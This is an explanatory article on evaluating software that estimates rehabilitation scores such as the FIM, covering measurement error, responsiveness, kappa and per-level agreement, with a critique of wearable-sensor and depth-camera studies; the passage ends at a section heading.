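Suppose the smallest gain that matters in a group of patients is 20 points on the total score, and the group's SD is 25. Whether an estimator can detect such a gain in one patient depends on its reliability. An ICC of 0.96 gives a minimal detectable change of 14 points, which is below the 20 points needed. An ICC of 0.90, which many papers would call excellent, gives 22 points, so some patients could make an important gain that is indistinguishable from error. An ICC of 0.83, the reliability Segal found when two institutions scored the same patients, gives 29 points.

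No single threshold can suit every patient. A patient admitted with a total of 110 can gain at most 16 points, and another patient's most important gain may be the single point from 5 to 6 on toileting. Nakazono and colleagues also warn that such thresholds apply only to similar patients, so a threshold for chronic stroke should not be used soon after a stroke.

In their review, the minimal detectable change for the leg section of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, which has a maximum of 34 points, ranged from 1.24 points when the same rater scored patients twice on the same day to 7.98 points in people with chronic stroke. The only estimate they found of an important difference was 6 points, based on chronic patients' own ratings of their improvement. All but the highest of the five minimal detectable changes for chronic stroke were below 6 points.

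Nakazono and colleagues think the time between assessments explains much of this variation. The studies of chronic patients waited one to three weeks before the second assessment, which gave patients more time to change or to have a good or bad day. A short interval can therefore make a measure look more precise than it will be on a ward.

### Repeating the measurement

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of a measure when researchers repeat it on patients who have not changed. For software, running the same file through the same program twice is a very weak test, since most programs will simply repeat their answer. A useful test changes something that should not affect the score:

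- **A new recording.** The same patient repeats the activity a few hours or a day later.
- **A new camera position.** Staff move the camera, or take off the sensor and have someone else put it back on.
- **A new software version.** Developers run stored recordings through the old and new versions and compare the results.

Each source of error adds to the total. Suppose a new recording adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, a new camera position adds 3, and a new version adds 2. If these errors are independent, the standard error of measurement is √(16 + 9 + 4), or 5.4 points, and the minimal detectable change is 15 points. A developer who tests only new recordings from a fixed camera will report a standard error of 4 points and a minimal detectable change of 11. A ward that relies on those figures but moves its camera between measurements may mistake measurement error for recovery.

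Software updates can also shift every patient's score in the same direction. If a new version scores everyone 3 points higher, every patient admitted before the update and discharged after it seems to gain 3 extra points. Averaging over many patients does not remove this error. Developers can detect it by scoring existing recordings with both versions and comparing the results using the Bland-Altman method.

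Choosing a retest interval is hard early in recovery, because a stroke patient may really have improved after a week, while after ten minutes the patient is in the same mood and just as tired. Some researchers avoid the problem by dividing a single recording. In *Advancing Wearable-Based Upper-Limb Stroke Recovery Assessment to the Clinic*, Liu, Pugliese and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 stroke survivors doing everyday tasks in a simulated apartment for an average of 50 minutes, then compared the scores from the two halves of each recording. This can show whether the score depends on which tasks the software analyses, but not whether it varies between days or when the sensors are put on again, because each person wore them only once.

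Liu and colleagues also trained their software to maximise the rank correlation between its output and clinical scores. Rank correlation depends only on the order in which each measure ranks patients. The output runs from 0 to 1 and is not in the units of the Fugl-Meyer or any other clinical scale, so readers cannot calculate a bias or limits of agreement from it directly.

### Tracking change within a patient

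Responsiveness is a measure's ability to detect change in a patient over time. Estimates that are highly accurate across patients may still miss this change, because scores usually differ far more between patients than they change within one patient.

An estimator's scores can correlate strongly with patients' true totals even if it detects no change. Suppose true FIM totals at admission have a standard deviation of 25, and gains during the stay have a standard deviation of 8 and are unrelated to where patients started. An estimator that gets every admission total exactly right and repeats it until discharge would correlate with the discharge totals at 25 / √(25² + 8²), or 0.95. For the same reason, an estimator has to be compared with the last recorded score. Real software may have a milder form of this fault if it relies on features that differ between patients but barely change during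 a stay, such as age or body build.

To test responsiveness, researchers subtract each patient's first estimate from the last and compare the result with the change in the reference score. The correlation is likely to be much lower than for single scores, because subtraction removes the stable differences between patients but keeps the errors from both measurements. If each score has a standard error of 5, the error variance of a change is 2 × 5², or 50. If real gains have a standard deviation of 8, their variance is 64. The measured gains then have a reliability of 64 / 114, or 0.56, compared with about 0.96 for the scores themselves. Two equally precise measures of the same gains, with independent errors, would therefore correlate at 0.56.

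### A wrist sensor tested over months

*Wearable-based digital biomarker provides a valid alternative to traditional clinical measures* (Wang, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared change measured by a wrist sensor with change on clinical scales. It analysed about 23,000 hours of recordings from 215 people. Sixty-one were in the subacute stage of stroke and were first assessed about a week after it, then up to seven more times over 24 weeks. Another 79 were in the chronic stage, at least six months after their stroke, and were assessed up to 14 times in a trial of arm therapy. The other 75 were healthy. At each assessment, therapists scored all the stroke survivors on the ARAT and also scored the subacute patients on the arm section of the Fugl-Meyer. Participants then wore the sensor for about 24 hours of ordinary life.

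The software picked out roughly straight wrist movements and divided each one where the wrist stopped or changed direction. It calculated features of these segments, such as how far the wrist travelled and how much its speed varied. A statistical model combined the features into a single score, mostly between 0 and 1, that followed the ARAT. The researchers trained the model on subacute and healthy participants, leaving out one person at a time for testing, and then applied it to the chronic group.

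| Result | Subacute stroke | Chronic stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ARAT scores | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| People with repeat assessments | 36 | 69 |
| Correlation between changes in the two scores | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval for that correlation | 0.32 to 0.77 | −0.27 to 0.20 |
| Detection of improvement (area under the curve) | 0.84 | 0.51 |

The area under the curve in the last row is the probability that the sensor score rose more in a randomly chosen patient who improved on the ARAT than in one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

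The sensor score therefore ranked chronic patients fairly well but gave no useful information about which of them had improved on the ARAT. The correlations of 0.84 and 0.77 alone would suggest that it works about as well in both groups. These correlations may also be inflated. The reported p-values suggest that the researchers included the healthy participants, whom they gave the maximum ARAT score without testing them, and this would widen the range of scores. The total amount of movement in the affected arm, a much simpler measure, correlated with the subacute patients' ARAT scores at 0.82, so correlation with scores at a single time point hardly distinguishes the two measures.

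In the subacute group, the correlation of 0.59 between changes is respectable given how much error change scores contain, but the interval is wide. The length of follow-up also varied between patients, which would produce some correlation by itself, because someone followed for 24 weeks has more time to improve on both measures than someone followed for four.

The researchers also report correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 between the average sensor score and the average clinical scores over the 24 weeks. This is weak evidence of responsiveness because the averages cover only eight time points, and most patients were recovering during that period. The number of weeks elapsed would also correlate strongly with the average clinical scores.

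Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result in chronic stroke to how little these patients changed. Their average ARAT gain was 4.7 points, less than the minimal detectable change of 6.7. This probably explains part of the result, but a rough calculation suggests that it does not explain all of it. The ARAT gains had a standard deviation of 4.4, and the ARAT's standard error was 2.42. Error therefore accounts for 2 × 2.42², or 11.7, of a total variance of 19.4, leaving about 40% as real differences in improvement. The same calculation for the sensor score leaves about 39%. If both measures had detected the same improvements, their changes should have correlated at about √(0.40 × 0.39), or 0.39, which is above the entire confidence interval for the observed correlation.

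One possible reason is that the ARAT measures capacity and the sensor measures performance, and therapy may improve one without the other. Another is that the sensor score contains more error than the study estimated. The researchers calculated its reliability by comparing alternate half-hour periods from the same day. The ICC(3,1) was 0.93 for subacute patients and 0.96 for chronic patients, but, as the researchers acknowledge, this leaves out day-to-day differences. If the sensor's standard error in chronic patients were 0.027 instead of 0.021, error could account for all the variation in its change scores.

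The same estimate of error supports the study's claim that the sensor is more sensitive than clinical scales. In subacute patients, the sensor's minimal detectable change was 0.10, compared with 0.21 for the ARAT rescaled to 0–1. But sensor scores may also change less when patients improve. In chronic stroke, the average gain was 76% of the minimal detectable change on the sensor and 70% on the ARAT, so the sensor's advantage was small.

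In a simulated trial, 48 patients per group would be enough with the sensor, 66% fewer than the 143 needed with the Fugl-Meyer. In a revised abstract, which names the score the Digital Arm Performance Scale, Wang and colleagues put the reduction at nearly 60%. They attribute it to the sensor's smaller measurement error, so the reduction could shrink further if that error proves larger when researchers repeat the measurement on different days.

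Some disagreements between the sensor and the clinical scales may come from limitations of the scales. Of the six patients for whom the sensor indicated an improvement but the ARAT did not, five had ARAT scores near the bottom or top of the scale, where it can easily miss change. The researchers take this as a sign that the sensor may be more accurate for such patients, but the study had no third measure of recovery to test this.

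### The COSMIN standards

COSMIN (Consensus-based Standards for the Selection of Health Measurement Instruments) is an international initiative that sets standards for studies of health measures. Its checklist rates each part of a study's design as very good, adequate, doubtful or inadequate. Nakazono and colleagues used three sections of it, which translate to FIM estimators as follows:

| Property | What the checklist asks for | What a study of a FIM estimator should report |
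|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable patients, a suitable interval, similar conditions, raters unaware of earlier scores, and an ICC for continuous scores | An ICC for new recordings on another day, with its form and the spread of patients' scores |
| Measurement error | The same design, with a standard error, minimal detectable change or limits of agreement | All three in FIM points, plus the bias at low, middle and high totals |
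| Responsiveness | Correlations between changes, or the area under the curve, compared with an accepted standard | Changes in the estimates compared with changes in FIM ratings by therapists who have not seen the estimates |

Conditions must be similar except for whatever the researchers are testing. In a study of camera position, for example, the camera should move while the patient, the activity and the software version stay the same. Software needs blinding too, because a program with access to a patient's earlier FIM scores may repeat them, which makes it look reliable and hides any failure to detect change.

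Studies of human ratings often do not meet these standards. Nakazono and colleagues assessed five studies of minimal detectable change, and only one scored adequate or better on more than half of the applicable items. One of the other four was their own earlier study, which they rated inadequate on whether patients had stayed stable between assessments.

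## Agreement on single items, level by level

A FIM total has 109 possible values, but a single item has only seven, and patients are rarely spread evenly across those seven. When most patients have the same score, a tool that always predicts that score can look accurate.

Suppose a hospital tests a tool on one item, toilet transfers, with 100 patients. The therapist gives 70 of them a 7, 20 of them a 5 and 10 of them a 2. The tool has not learned to distinguish between patients and returns a 7 for everyone.

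| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | (70/70 + 0/20 + 0/10) / 3 | 33% |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − 330 / 330 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | (70 × 0 + 20 × 2 + 10 × 5) / 100 | 0.9 points |
| MAE averaged over the three occupied levels | (0 + 2 + 5) / 3 | 2.3 points |

Accuracy is the share of patients who get exactly the right score. A tool can be 70% accurate and still be wrong about all 30 patients in a group of 100 who need a helper. Accuracy can be even more misleading when a class is rarer. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give an example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A rule that labels every case negative is 99% accurate. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positive cases is only 95% accurate, because it also raises 495 false alarms.

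Balanced accuracy corrects for this by working out the accuracy at each level separately and then taking the plain average:

balanced accuracy = (1 / K) × the sum, over the K occupied levels, of (patients scored correctly at that level / patients at that level)

A tool that gives every patient the same score has a balanced accuracy of 1/K on an item with K levels, however the patients are distributed across them. The 33% in the table is therefore the balanced accuracy of a tool with no information on a three-level item. In the example from Baygin and colleagues, always predicting "negative" gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and the screening model has 87.5%, so the model correctly ranks higher.

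Balanced accuracy also has two weaknesses. It ignores the size of an error, so it would stay at 33% if the tool gave the ten most dependent patients a 3 instead of a 7, even though a 3 would be a far safer mistake. It also gives much more weight to each patient at a rare level. In this example, scoring one patient correctly adds 3.3 percentage points at level 2 but only 0.5 at level 7.

### Errors in points

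The MAE of 0.9 suggests that the tool is usually within a point of the therapist. In fact, no patient has an error of about one point. Seventy have no error, 20 have an error of two points and 10 have an error of five. Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani, in *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression*, proposed calculating the MAE at each level first and then averaging over the levels:

MAE averaged over levels = (1 / K) × the sum, over the K occupied levels, of the MAE at that level

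If every level has the same number of patients, this equals the ordinary MAE. Here it is 2.3 instead of 0.9, because the ten patients with an error of five points together count as much as the 70 with none.

A program can do worse than a constant answer on ordinary MAE but better when the error is averaged over levels. Baccianella and colleagues trained a program to predict hotel reviewers' ratings, from one to five stars, from the text of their reviews. On ratings of value for money, the program's ordinary MAE was 0.85, worse than the 0.76 they got by giving every review the same number of stars. Averaged over levels, the program's error was 1.09, against 1.20 for the best constant answer. They also warn that developers who choose a program's settings by ordinary MAE may end up with software that behaves much like a constant answer.

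Averaging over levels introduces its own bias towards answers in the middle of the scale. In the toilet-transfer example, giving everyone a 5 produces a lower averaged error than giving everyone a 7 (1.7 against 2.3), although its ordinary MAE is nearly twice as large (1.7 against 0.9). On an item with patients at all seven levels, always answering 4 gives an averaged error of 1.71, so a FIM estimator's averaged error is meaningful only if it is lower than that.

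### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each reference score went with each estimate. Here is one for a second tool, which does use the video, on the same 100 patients:

| Therapist's score | Tool gives 2 | Tool gives 5 | Tool gives 7 | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 7 | 26 | 67 | 100 |

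The model's accuracy is 77%, only seven percentage points higher than a baseline that predicts level 7 for every patient. Its balanced accuracy is 65%, nearly twice the baseline's, because it correctly scores 86% of patients at level 7, 60% at level 5 and 50% at level 2.

Researchers usually read the table by rows, starting from the therapist's score, but a nurse who has only the estimate needs to read it by columns. Of the 67 patients whom the tool gives a 7, seven (about 10%) need a helper, and one of those needs maximal assistance. This error rate applies only to wards with a similar mix of patients. If a ward had 70 patients at each of the three levels and the tool performed as before at each level, it would give 88 patients a 7, and 28 of them (32%) would need a helper.

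### Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the tool would achieve if it handed out the same numbers of 2s, 5s and 7s to patients at random. For each level, multiply the therapist's share of that score by the tool's share, then add up the results:

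chance agreement = 0.10 × 0.07 + 0.20 × 0.26 + 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.528

kappa = (0.77 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.51

For the tool that always answers 7, chance agreement is 0.70 × 1, or 0.70. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a similar example in which two people classify 100 subjects and one of them always answers "No". They agree on 80% of the subjects, but kappa is 0.

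Unweighted kappa, like balanced accuracy, ignores the size of an error. The most common weighted version, quadratic weighted kappa, multiplies each disagreement by the square of the gap in points:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of squared gap × observed patients) / (sum of squared gap × patients expected by chance)

The expected number in each cell of the confusion matrix is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of patients. For example, chance would put 70 × 26 / 100, or 18.2, patients in the cell where the therapist gives a 7 and the tool a 5. It would put 20 × 67 / 100, or 13.4, in the opposite cell. Patients on whom the two agree have a gap of zero and drop out, which leaves three pairs of scores:

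| Scores given | Squared gap | Observed patients | Expected patients | Gap × observed | Gap × expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 4 | 16 | 31.6 | 64 | 126.4 |
| 2 and 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 | 54 | 36.0 |
| 2 and 7 | 25 | 1 | 11.6 | 25 | 290.0 |
| Sum | | | | 143 | 452.4 |

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − 143 / 452.4 = 0.68

The one patient who should have had a 2 but got a 7 adds 25 to the observed sum, while six patients whom the tool confused between 5 and 7 add 24 in total. With linear weights, which use the gap itself instead of its square, kappa is 0.59. The same table gives kappas of 0.51, 0.59 and 0.68 depending on the weights, so readers can't interpret a reported kappa without knowing which weights were used.

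Because most errors are small, quadratic weights usually give the highest kappa, but not always. In *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, Li, Gao and Yu (2023) recalculated the kappas from another team's study, which rated liver tumours' response to treatment on a scale of three ordered categories. For one radiologist, compared with the reference standard on 31 patients, kappa was 0.57 without weights, 0.67 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights. For another, who confused the best response with the worst in five of 14 disagreements, kappa fell from 0.22 without weights to 0.18 with quadratic weights.

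Quadratic weighted kappa is nearly the same quantity as the absolute-agreement ICC, so it falls when a tool scores everyone too high. It also treats the steps of the scale as equal, so on a FIM item it counts a confusion between 5 and 6 as much as one between 2 and 3. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) point out in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* that any distance between levels is arbitrary.

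### How the mix of patients changes kappa

If the hospital excludes the ten patients at level 2 from the test, the second tool scores the other 90 as before. Accuracy rises from 77% to 80%, and the MAE falls from 0.55 to 0.42, because the tool did worst on the excluded patients. But quadratic weighted kappa falls from 0.68 to 0.52. The remaining patients are more alike, so the disagreement expected by chance is much smaller, and the tool's errors are larger relative to it.

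*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect in a study where two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Both answered "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the same 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

Kappa can even be negative when agreement is nearly complete. Suppose two therapists both give a 7 to 98 of 100 patients, and each gives a 6 to one patient whom the other gives a 7. They agree 98% of the time and never differ by more than a point, yet weighted kappa is −0.01. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports this "kappa paradox" on scales where nearly all the ratings were the same.

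Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is how well a tool can tell patients apart, from agreement, which is how close two scores are. Kappa with quadratic weights measures reliability. On a ward where nearly everyone is at level 7, a low kappa correctly indicates that the test gives little evidence that the tool can tell patients apart. This is a better reading than the critics' view that the low value is a defect of kappa. Researchers need the MAE or the confusion matrix to find out whether the tool makes many errors there.

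The effect also appears in published work on the FIM. For hip-fracture patients, Nishiyama and colleagues found a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.66 for estimates from physical therapists' notes and 0.69 for estimates from occupational therapists' notes. Kappa was lower, between 0.48 and 0.56, within groups of patients who had similar scores at admission.

Pooling several items into one kappa can inflate it badly. Suppose 80 patients score 1 and 20 score 3 on stairs, while on eating 80 score 7 and 20 score 5. A tool that gives every patient 1 on stairs and 7 on eating has a kappa of 0 on each item. If researchers pool the 200 scores, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.95, because the tool's scores, like the patients' actual scores, are much lower on stairs than on eating. Nishiyama and colleagues' overall figure of 0.713 pools all the FIM items, so part of it may reflect differences between items.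 Those differences can't explain all of it, since the software's errors were much smaller than those of a rule that gave each item its most frequent score for the patient's diagnosis.

### Why "substantial" agreement is a convention

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The most popular labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), who called a kappa above 0.80 "almost perfect", above 0.60 "substantial", above 0.40 "moderate", above 0.20 "fair", from 0 to 0.20 "slight" and below 0 "poor". Bland presents these labels alongside Altman's more modest 1991 version, in which the top two bands are "very good" and "good", and a kappa between 0 and 0.20 is "poor".

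The cut-offs are round numbers, and nobody derived them from the consequences of an error. Bland says the labels are only a guide and do not help much in interpreting what an assessment means clinically. Vanbelle and colleagues object that researchers apply such labels regardless of which statistic they calculated. The second tool's agreement with the therapist is "moderate" without weights and "substantial" with quadratic weights. Excluding the ten patients at level 2 lowers it to "moderate" even with quadratic weights.

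*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappas cannot be compared reliably across studies, since they depend on the number of categories and on how common each one is. Labels such as "substantial" hide this by grouping kappas that may not be comparable. Nishiyama and colleagues' kappa of 0.713 counts as "substantial", although 22% of the estimates behind it were wrong by two points or more.

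### Agreement within one point

Some studies count an estimate as correct if it is no more than one point from the reference score. On a seven-level item, this rule accepts three of the seven possible answers for most patients. A tool that picked levels at random would be within one point 39% of the time if patients were spread evenly across the levels.

The within-one-point standard is even easier to meet because real patients are unevenly spread across the levels. In the toilet-transfer example, a tool that gives everyone a 6 is within one point for 90 of the 100 patients, since both 5 and 7 count as correct, but it gives no patient the exact score. In Nishiyama and colleagues' study, 78% of estimates were within one point of the reference score, but only 46% were equal to it.

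The standard is most misleading at the threshold of independence, between 5 and 6. Imagine 100 patients, 20 each at levels 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a tool that is perfect except that it swaps 5 and 6:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Within one point | 100% |
| Exact agreement | 60% |
| MAE | 0.4 points |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.93 |
| Patients who need a helper but appear independent | 20 of 60 |
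| Independent patients who appear to need a helper | 20 of 40 |

If a ward used this tool to decide who may go to the toilet alone, a third of the patients who need a helper would not have one, even though the tool's agreement is "almost perfect" by Landis and Koch's labels.

A one-point tolerance is reasonable in one respect, because therapists themselves often differ by a point. Kohler and colleagues found that two units gave the same item score to only about half of the patients who moved between them. A one-point error also matters less at some levels than at others. Patients at levels 2 and 3, for example, both need a helper who does a good part of the work. But *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) notes that a fixed margin makes a measure miss some errors, and on the FIM these include the errors that matter most. Researchers who report agreement within one point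 should therefore also report how many estimates fall on the wrong side of the line between levels 5 and 6.

### Merging levels

Low scores are often rare, and software can't learn to recognise a level from three or four examples, so many researchers merge levels. *Movement-Specific Analysis for FIM Score Classification Using Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning*, for example, separated level 7 from levels 1 to 6. Merging levels puts more patients in a class, which makes training easier and the measured accuracy less erratic.

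The results then show only whether an estimate falls on the correct side of the cut. A cut between 5 and 6 separates patients who need a helper from those who do not. With a cut between 6 and 7, a man who walks safely on his own with a cane is in the same class as one who cannot stand. Neither cut distinguishes a patient who needs supervision from one whom a nurse has to lift, and neither would register a recovery from 2 to 5.

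Merging also raises the figures without any change in the software. If the hospital merges levels 2 and 5 in the second tool's confusion matrix, the six patients whom the tool confused between those levels now count as correct:

| Measure | Three levels | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 81% |
| Balanced accuracy of a constant answer | 33% | 50% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.51 | 0.61 |

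Balanced accuracy rises when levels are merged partly because the baseline is higher. A tool that always gives the same answer scores 50% with two classes, 33% with three and 14% with seven, so a balanced accuracy of 60% is poor for two classes but might be impressive for seven. Rescaling the figures so that a constant answer scores 0 and a perfect tool scores 1 does not make them comparable. On that scale, the second tool still rises from 0.48 to 0.62, because merging removed some of the distinctions it often got wrong.

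Moving the cut also changes kappa, because it changes the sizes of the two classes. Bland gives a formula for two observers who are each right with the same probability, whatever the patient's true class. If both are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on about 90% of patients. Kappa is then 0.81 if the cut splits the patients evenly, but 0.45 if it leaves 5% on one side.

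Merging levels is sensible when one has too few patients to support any conclusion and the merged levels lead to similar care. Levels 1 and 2 are a natural pair for some purposes, since both mean that a helper does more than half the work. Researchers should decide which levels to merge before they see the results, or they may pick the grouping that makes the software look best. If the software outputs all seven levels, they can publish both the full and the merged results. If the model was trained on only two classes, they can publish only the merged results, because its output doesn't distinguish all seven levels.

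### Why estimates drift towards the middle

Estimates drift towards the middle of the scale, which makes estimators rate the most independent patients too low. The same drift may explain why Nishiyama and colleagues' software overrated the most dependent patients. It would appear even in well-designed, properly trained software.

Suppose the software's evidence about a patient consists of the true score plus random noise, and only 70% of the variation in that evidence comes from real differences between patients. When the evidence points to a very low score, the patient is probably dependent, but some of the low reading is probably noise. The estimate with the smallest average squared error allows for this by moving part of the way back to the average patient:

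estimate = average score + 0.7 × (score suggested by the evidence − average score)

The noise averages out over many patients with the same true score, but the factor of 0.7 remains. On an item where the average is 5, this gives:

| True score | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6.4 | −0.6 |

The limits of the scale add to the effect. A tool that only gives scores from 1 to 7 cannot underrate a patient at level 1 or overrate one at level 7, so any error at those levels puts the estimate closer to the middle of the scale.

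The estimates drift towards the average score in the training data, which may be far from the middle of the scale. In the toilet-transfer example, the average score is 6.1. With the same factor of 0.7, estimates would be about 0.3 points too low on average for patients at level 7 and about 1.2 points too high for patients at level 2, so the error is largest for the small group who need the most help.

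Developers can undo the drift by stretching the estimates back out, which here means dropping the factor of 0.7. The errors at each level then average zero, except where the ends of the scale limit the estimates. But stretching also restores the full noise, so the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) grows by about 20%. Stretching is worthwhile if a ward wants to avoid overrating its most dependent patients as a group, but the unstretched estimates are better if it only wants the smallest error for the average patient.

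Errors in the reference scores can produce the same pattern even when the software is accurate. Some patients whose true comprehension score is higher get a 1 because the therapist was too strict that day. Ottenbacher and colleagues found a median reliability of 0.61 for this item. At that reliability and an average score of 5, patients with a recorded score of 1 would have an average true score of about 5 − 0.61 × 4, or 2.6. Software that returned every true score exactly would seem to overrate these patients by 1.6 points on average.

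Researchers with two independent ratings can avoid this problem if they sort the patients by the first therapist's scores and measure the software's errors against the second therapist's. The second therapist's errors are unrelated to how the patients were sorted, so perfect software would show no average error in any group. Any average error that does appear comes from the software.

### From items to totals

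If each of 18 items has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the errors partly cancel, and the error in the total has a standard deviation of √18, or 4.2 points. But an estimator's errors may well be correlated, because it often scores many items from the same clip or note. If a patient performs unusually well on camera, for example, several estimates will be too high. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the error in the total is √(18 + 18 × 17 × 0.3), or 10.5 points.

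Drift towards the middle can either cancel or accumulate, depending on the patient. The table below assumes that every item has an average of 5 and that the estimates drift by the factor of 0.7:

| Patient | True total | Average estimated total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 on nine items, 3 on the other nine | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 7 on every item | 126 | 115.2 | −10.8 |
| 2 on nine items, 3 on the other nine | 45 | 58.5 | +13.5 |
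| 2 on every item | 36 | 52.2 | +16.2 |

The first patient's total is correct although every item is wrong by 0.6 points. Such a patient might move about without help but need a lot of help with memory and problem solving, and the errors on the two sets of items cancel. For the patients at the bottom of the table, all 18 errors are in the same direction, so they add up. Under Japan's fee rules, the patient with a true total of 45 would not be classed as a severe case if the estimate of 58.5 were used.

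Total scores can therefore agree well across a whole ward even when the errors for its most dependent patients are large. The overall average error can also be close to zero despite these errors. In the second tool's confusion matrix, it is only +0.03 points because many small underestimates at level 7 offset a few large overestimates at level 2.

### What to report for each item

The full confusion matrix for each item, with all seven levels and the number of patients at each, is the most useful result a study can publish. Readers can use it to calculate every measure in this section, choose their own weights, or merge levels to suit their ward, none of which they can do with only a kappa and a verbal label.

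Beside the matrix, the study should give the size and direction of the errors at each level. For the second tool, the summary would look like this:

| Therapist's score | Patients | Exactly right | 95% interval | Average error | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 86% | 76% to 92% | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% | +1.7 | 1.7 |

The intervals assume that each score comes from a different patient, and they should be wider if any patient appears more than once. At level 2, the interval runs from 24% to 76%, so ten patients are too few to establish whether the tool usually scores people who need maximal assistance correctly. Levels 1, 3, 4 and 6 had no patients in this test, but they belong in the table with a zero in the second column, because the tool's accuracy at those levels is unknown.

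## Scores estimated from video and motion sensors

The main recent attempt to estimate FIM items from video is *Movement-Specific Analysis for FIM Score Classification Using Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning*, published in November 2025 by Jun Masaki and colleagues from Hiroshima University. The researchers recorded 277 rehabilitation inpatients at five Japanese hospitals with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in a scene. The patients, whose average age was 72, did simple exercises of about ten seconds each, such as reaching forward, squatting or raising their arms while seated, instead of the activities the FIM rates. The software used one exercise at a time to estimate how independent each patient was in five activities, which were three kinds of transfer (to a bed or chair, to a toilet, and to a tub or shower), walking or wheelchair use, and stairs. Experienced physical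 therapists supplied the reference scores. The researchers hope people will eventually be able to do the exercises at home.

### From the camera to a score

The camera was a Kinect v2, which Microsoft designed for video games. It records 30 frames per second, and software turns each frame into a stick figure, a set of joint positions in three dimensions. The estimator uses only the stick figure, so it is less sensitive to the room and the lighting, but it also has no data on any cane, handrail or helper.

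The researchers first clean the recording. They fill gaps by drawing a straight line between the frames on either side, then smooth the positions with two filters, each covering 15 frames, or half a second. This smoothing flattens most movements that repeat more than about twice a second, so it largely removes tremor and quick balance corrections. The researchers also drop eight points at the hands and feet, partly because the camera tracks them poorly.

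For each remaining joint in each frame, the software then calculates nine numbers: three coordinates, three velocities and three angles. The angles describe how the line from a joint to its neighbour nearer the centre of the body is tilted against the three axes of the room:

velocity = change in position since the previous frame / time between frames

angle with an axis = arccos(component of the line along that axis / length of the line)

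These numbers go into a graph network, which treats the skeleton as a set of points joined by lines. In each layer, the network updates a joint's numbers by mixing in those of its neighbours. It weights neighbours nearer the centre of the body differently from those farther out. After one layer, the elbow's numbers contain information about the shoulder and the wrist. The network also mixes each joint's numbers with the same joint's numbers from nearby frames.

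A recurrent layer then processes the sequence forwards and backwards, so that the start of a reach can affect how the network interprets the end. After that, an attention layer gives each joint and each moment a weight and adds everything up:

summary = sum over moments of (time weight × sum over joints of (joint weight × joint's numbers))

The network uses this summary to calculate the probability that the patient belongs to each class. The design allows up to seven classes, but the researchers used only two: level 7, and levels 1 to 6 combined. They trained on five-second clips from 80% of the data, tested on the other 20%, and repeated the training from ten random starting points.

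### Results for five activities

| FIM item | Scores of 7 | Scores of 1–6 | Best exercise | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, chair or wheelchair transfer | 153 | 124 | Reaching forward while standing | 72.92% |
| Toilet transfer | 151 | 126 | Reaching forward while standing | 70.33% |
| Tub or shower transfer | 115 | 161 | Squatting | 78.79% |
| Walking or wheelchair | 120 | 156 | Raising the arms while seated | 74.33% |
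| Stairs | 72 | 204 | Standing still | 70.09% |

The network got 67.92% averaged over all exercises and items, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. The figures in the table are higher partly because each is the best of several exercises.

If the walking estimates are right for 74.33% of the patients in each class, then in a group like this one the software would correctly give a 7 to 89 of the 120 patients at level 7 and wrongly give a 7 to 40 of the other 156. Of the patients given a 7, 31% would actually have a lower score.

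The network's recurrent and attention layers seem to contribute very little. With joint positions alone, a basic graph network had an average balanced accuracy of 64.82%. Adding velocities and angles raised this to 67.58%. The recurrent layer then raised it to 67.62% and the attention layer to 67.92%, a combined gain of 0.34 percentage points when results typically varied by more than seven. Masaki and colleagues compared only versions of their own network and did not test a simple rule, such as an estimate from the patient's age and diagnosis, so it is hard to say how much the video adds to what ward staff already know.

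The software cannot score an exercise that a patient is unable to do, because there is no usable clip. The study excluded clips shorter than five seconds, and some patients had only partial recordings, but it gives the number of scores for each FIM item and not for each exercise. On a ward, the patients without a clip would probably be the most dependent, so a result such as 78.79% for squatting may apply only to people who are fit enough to try it.

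### Level 6 does not mean needing help

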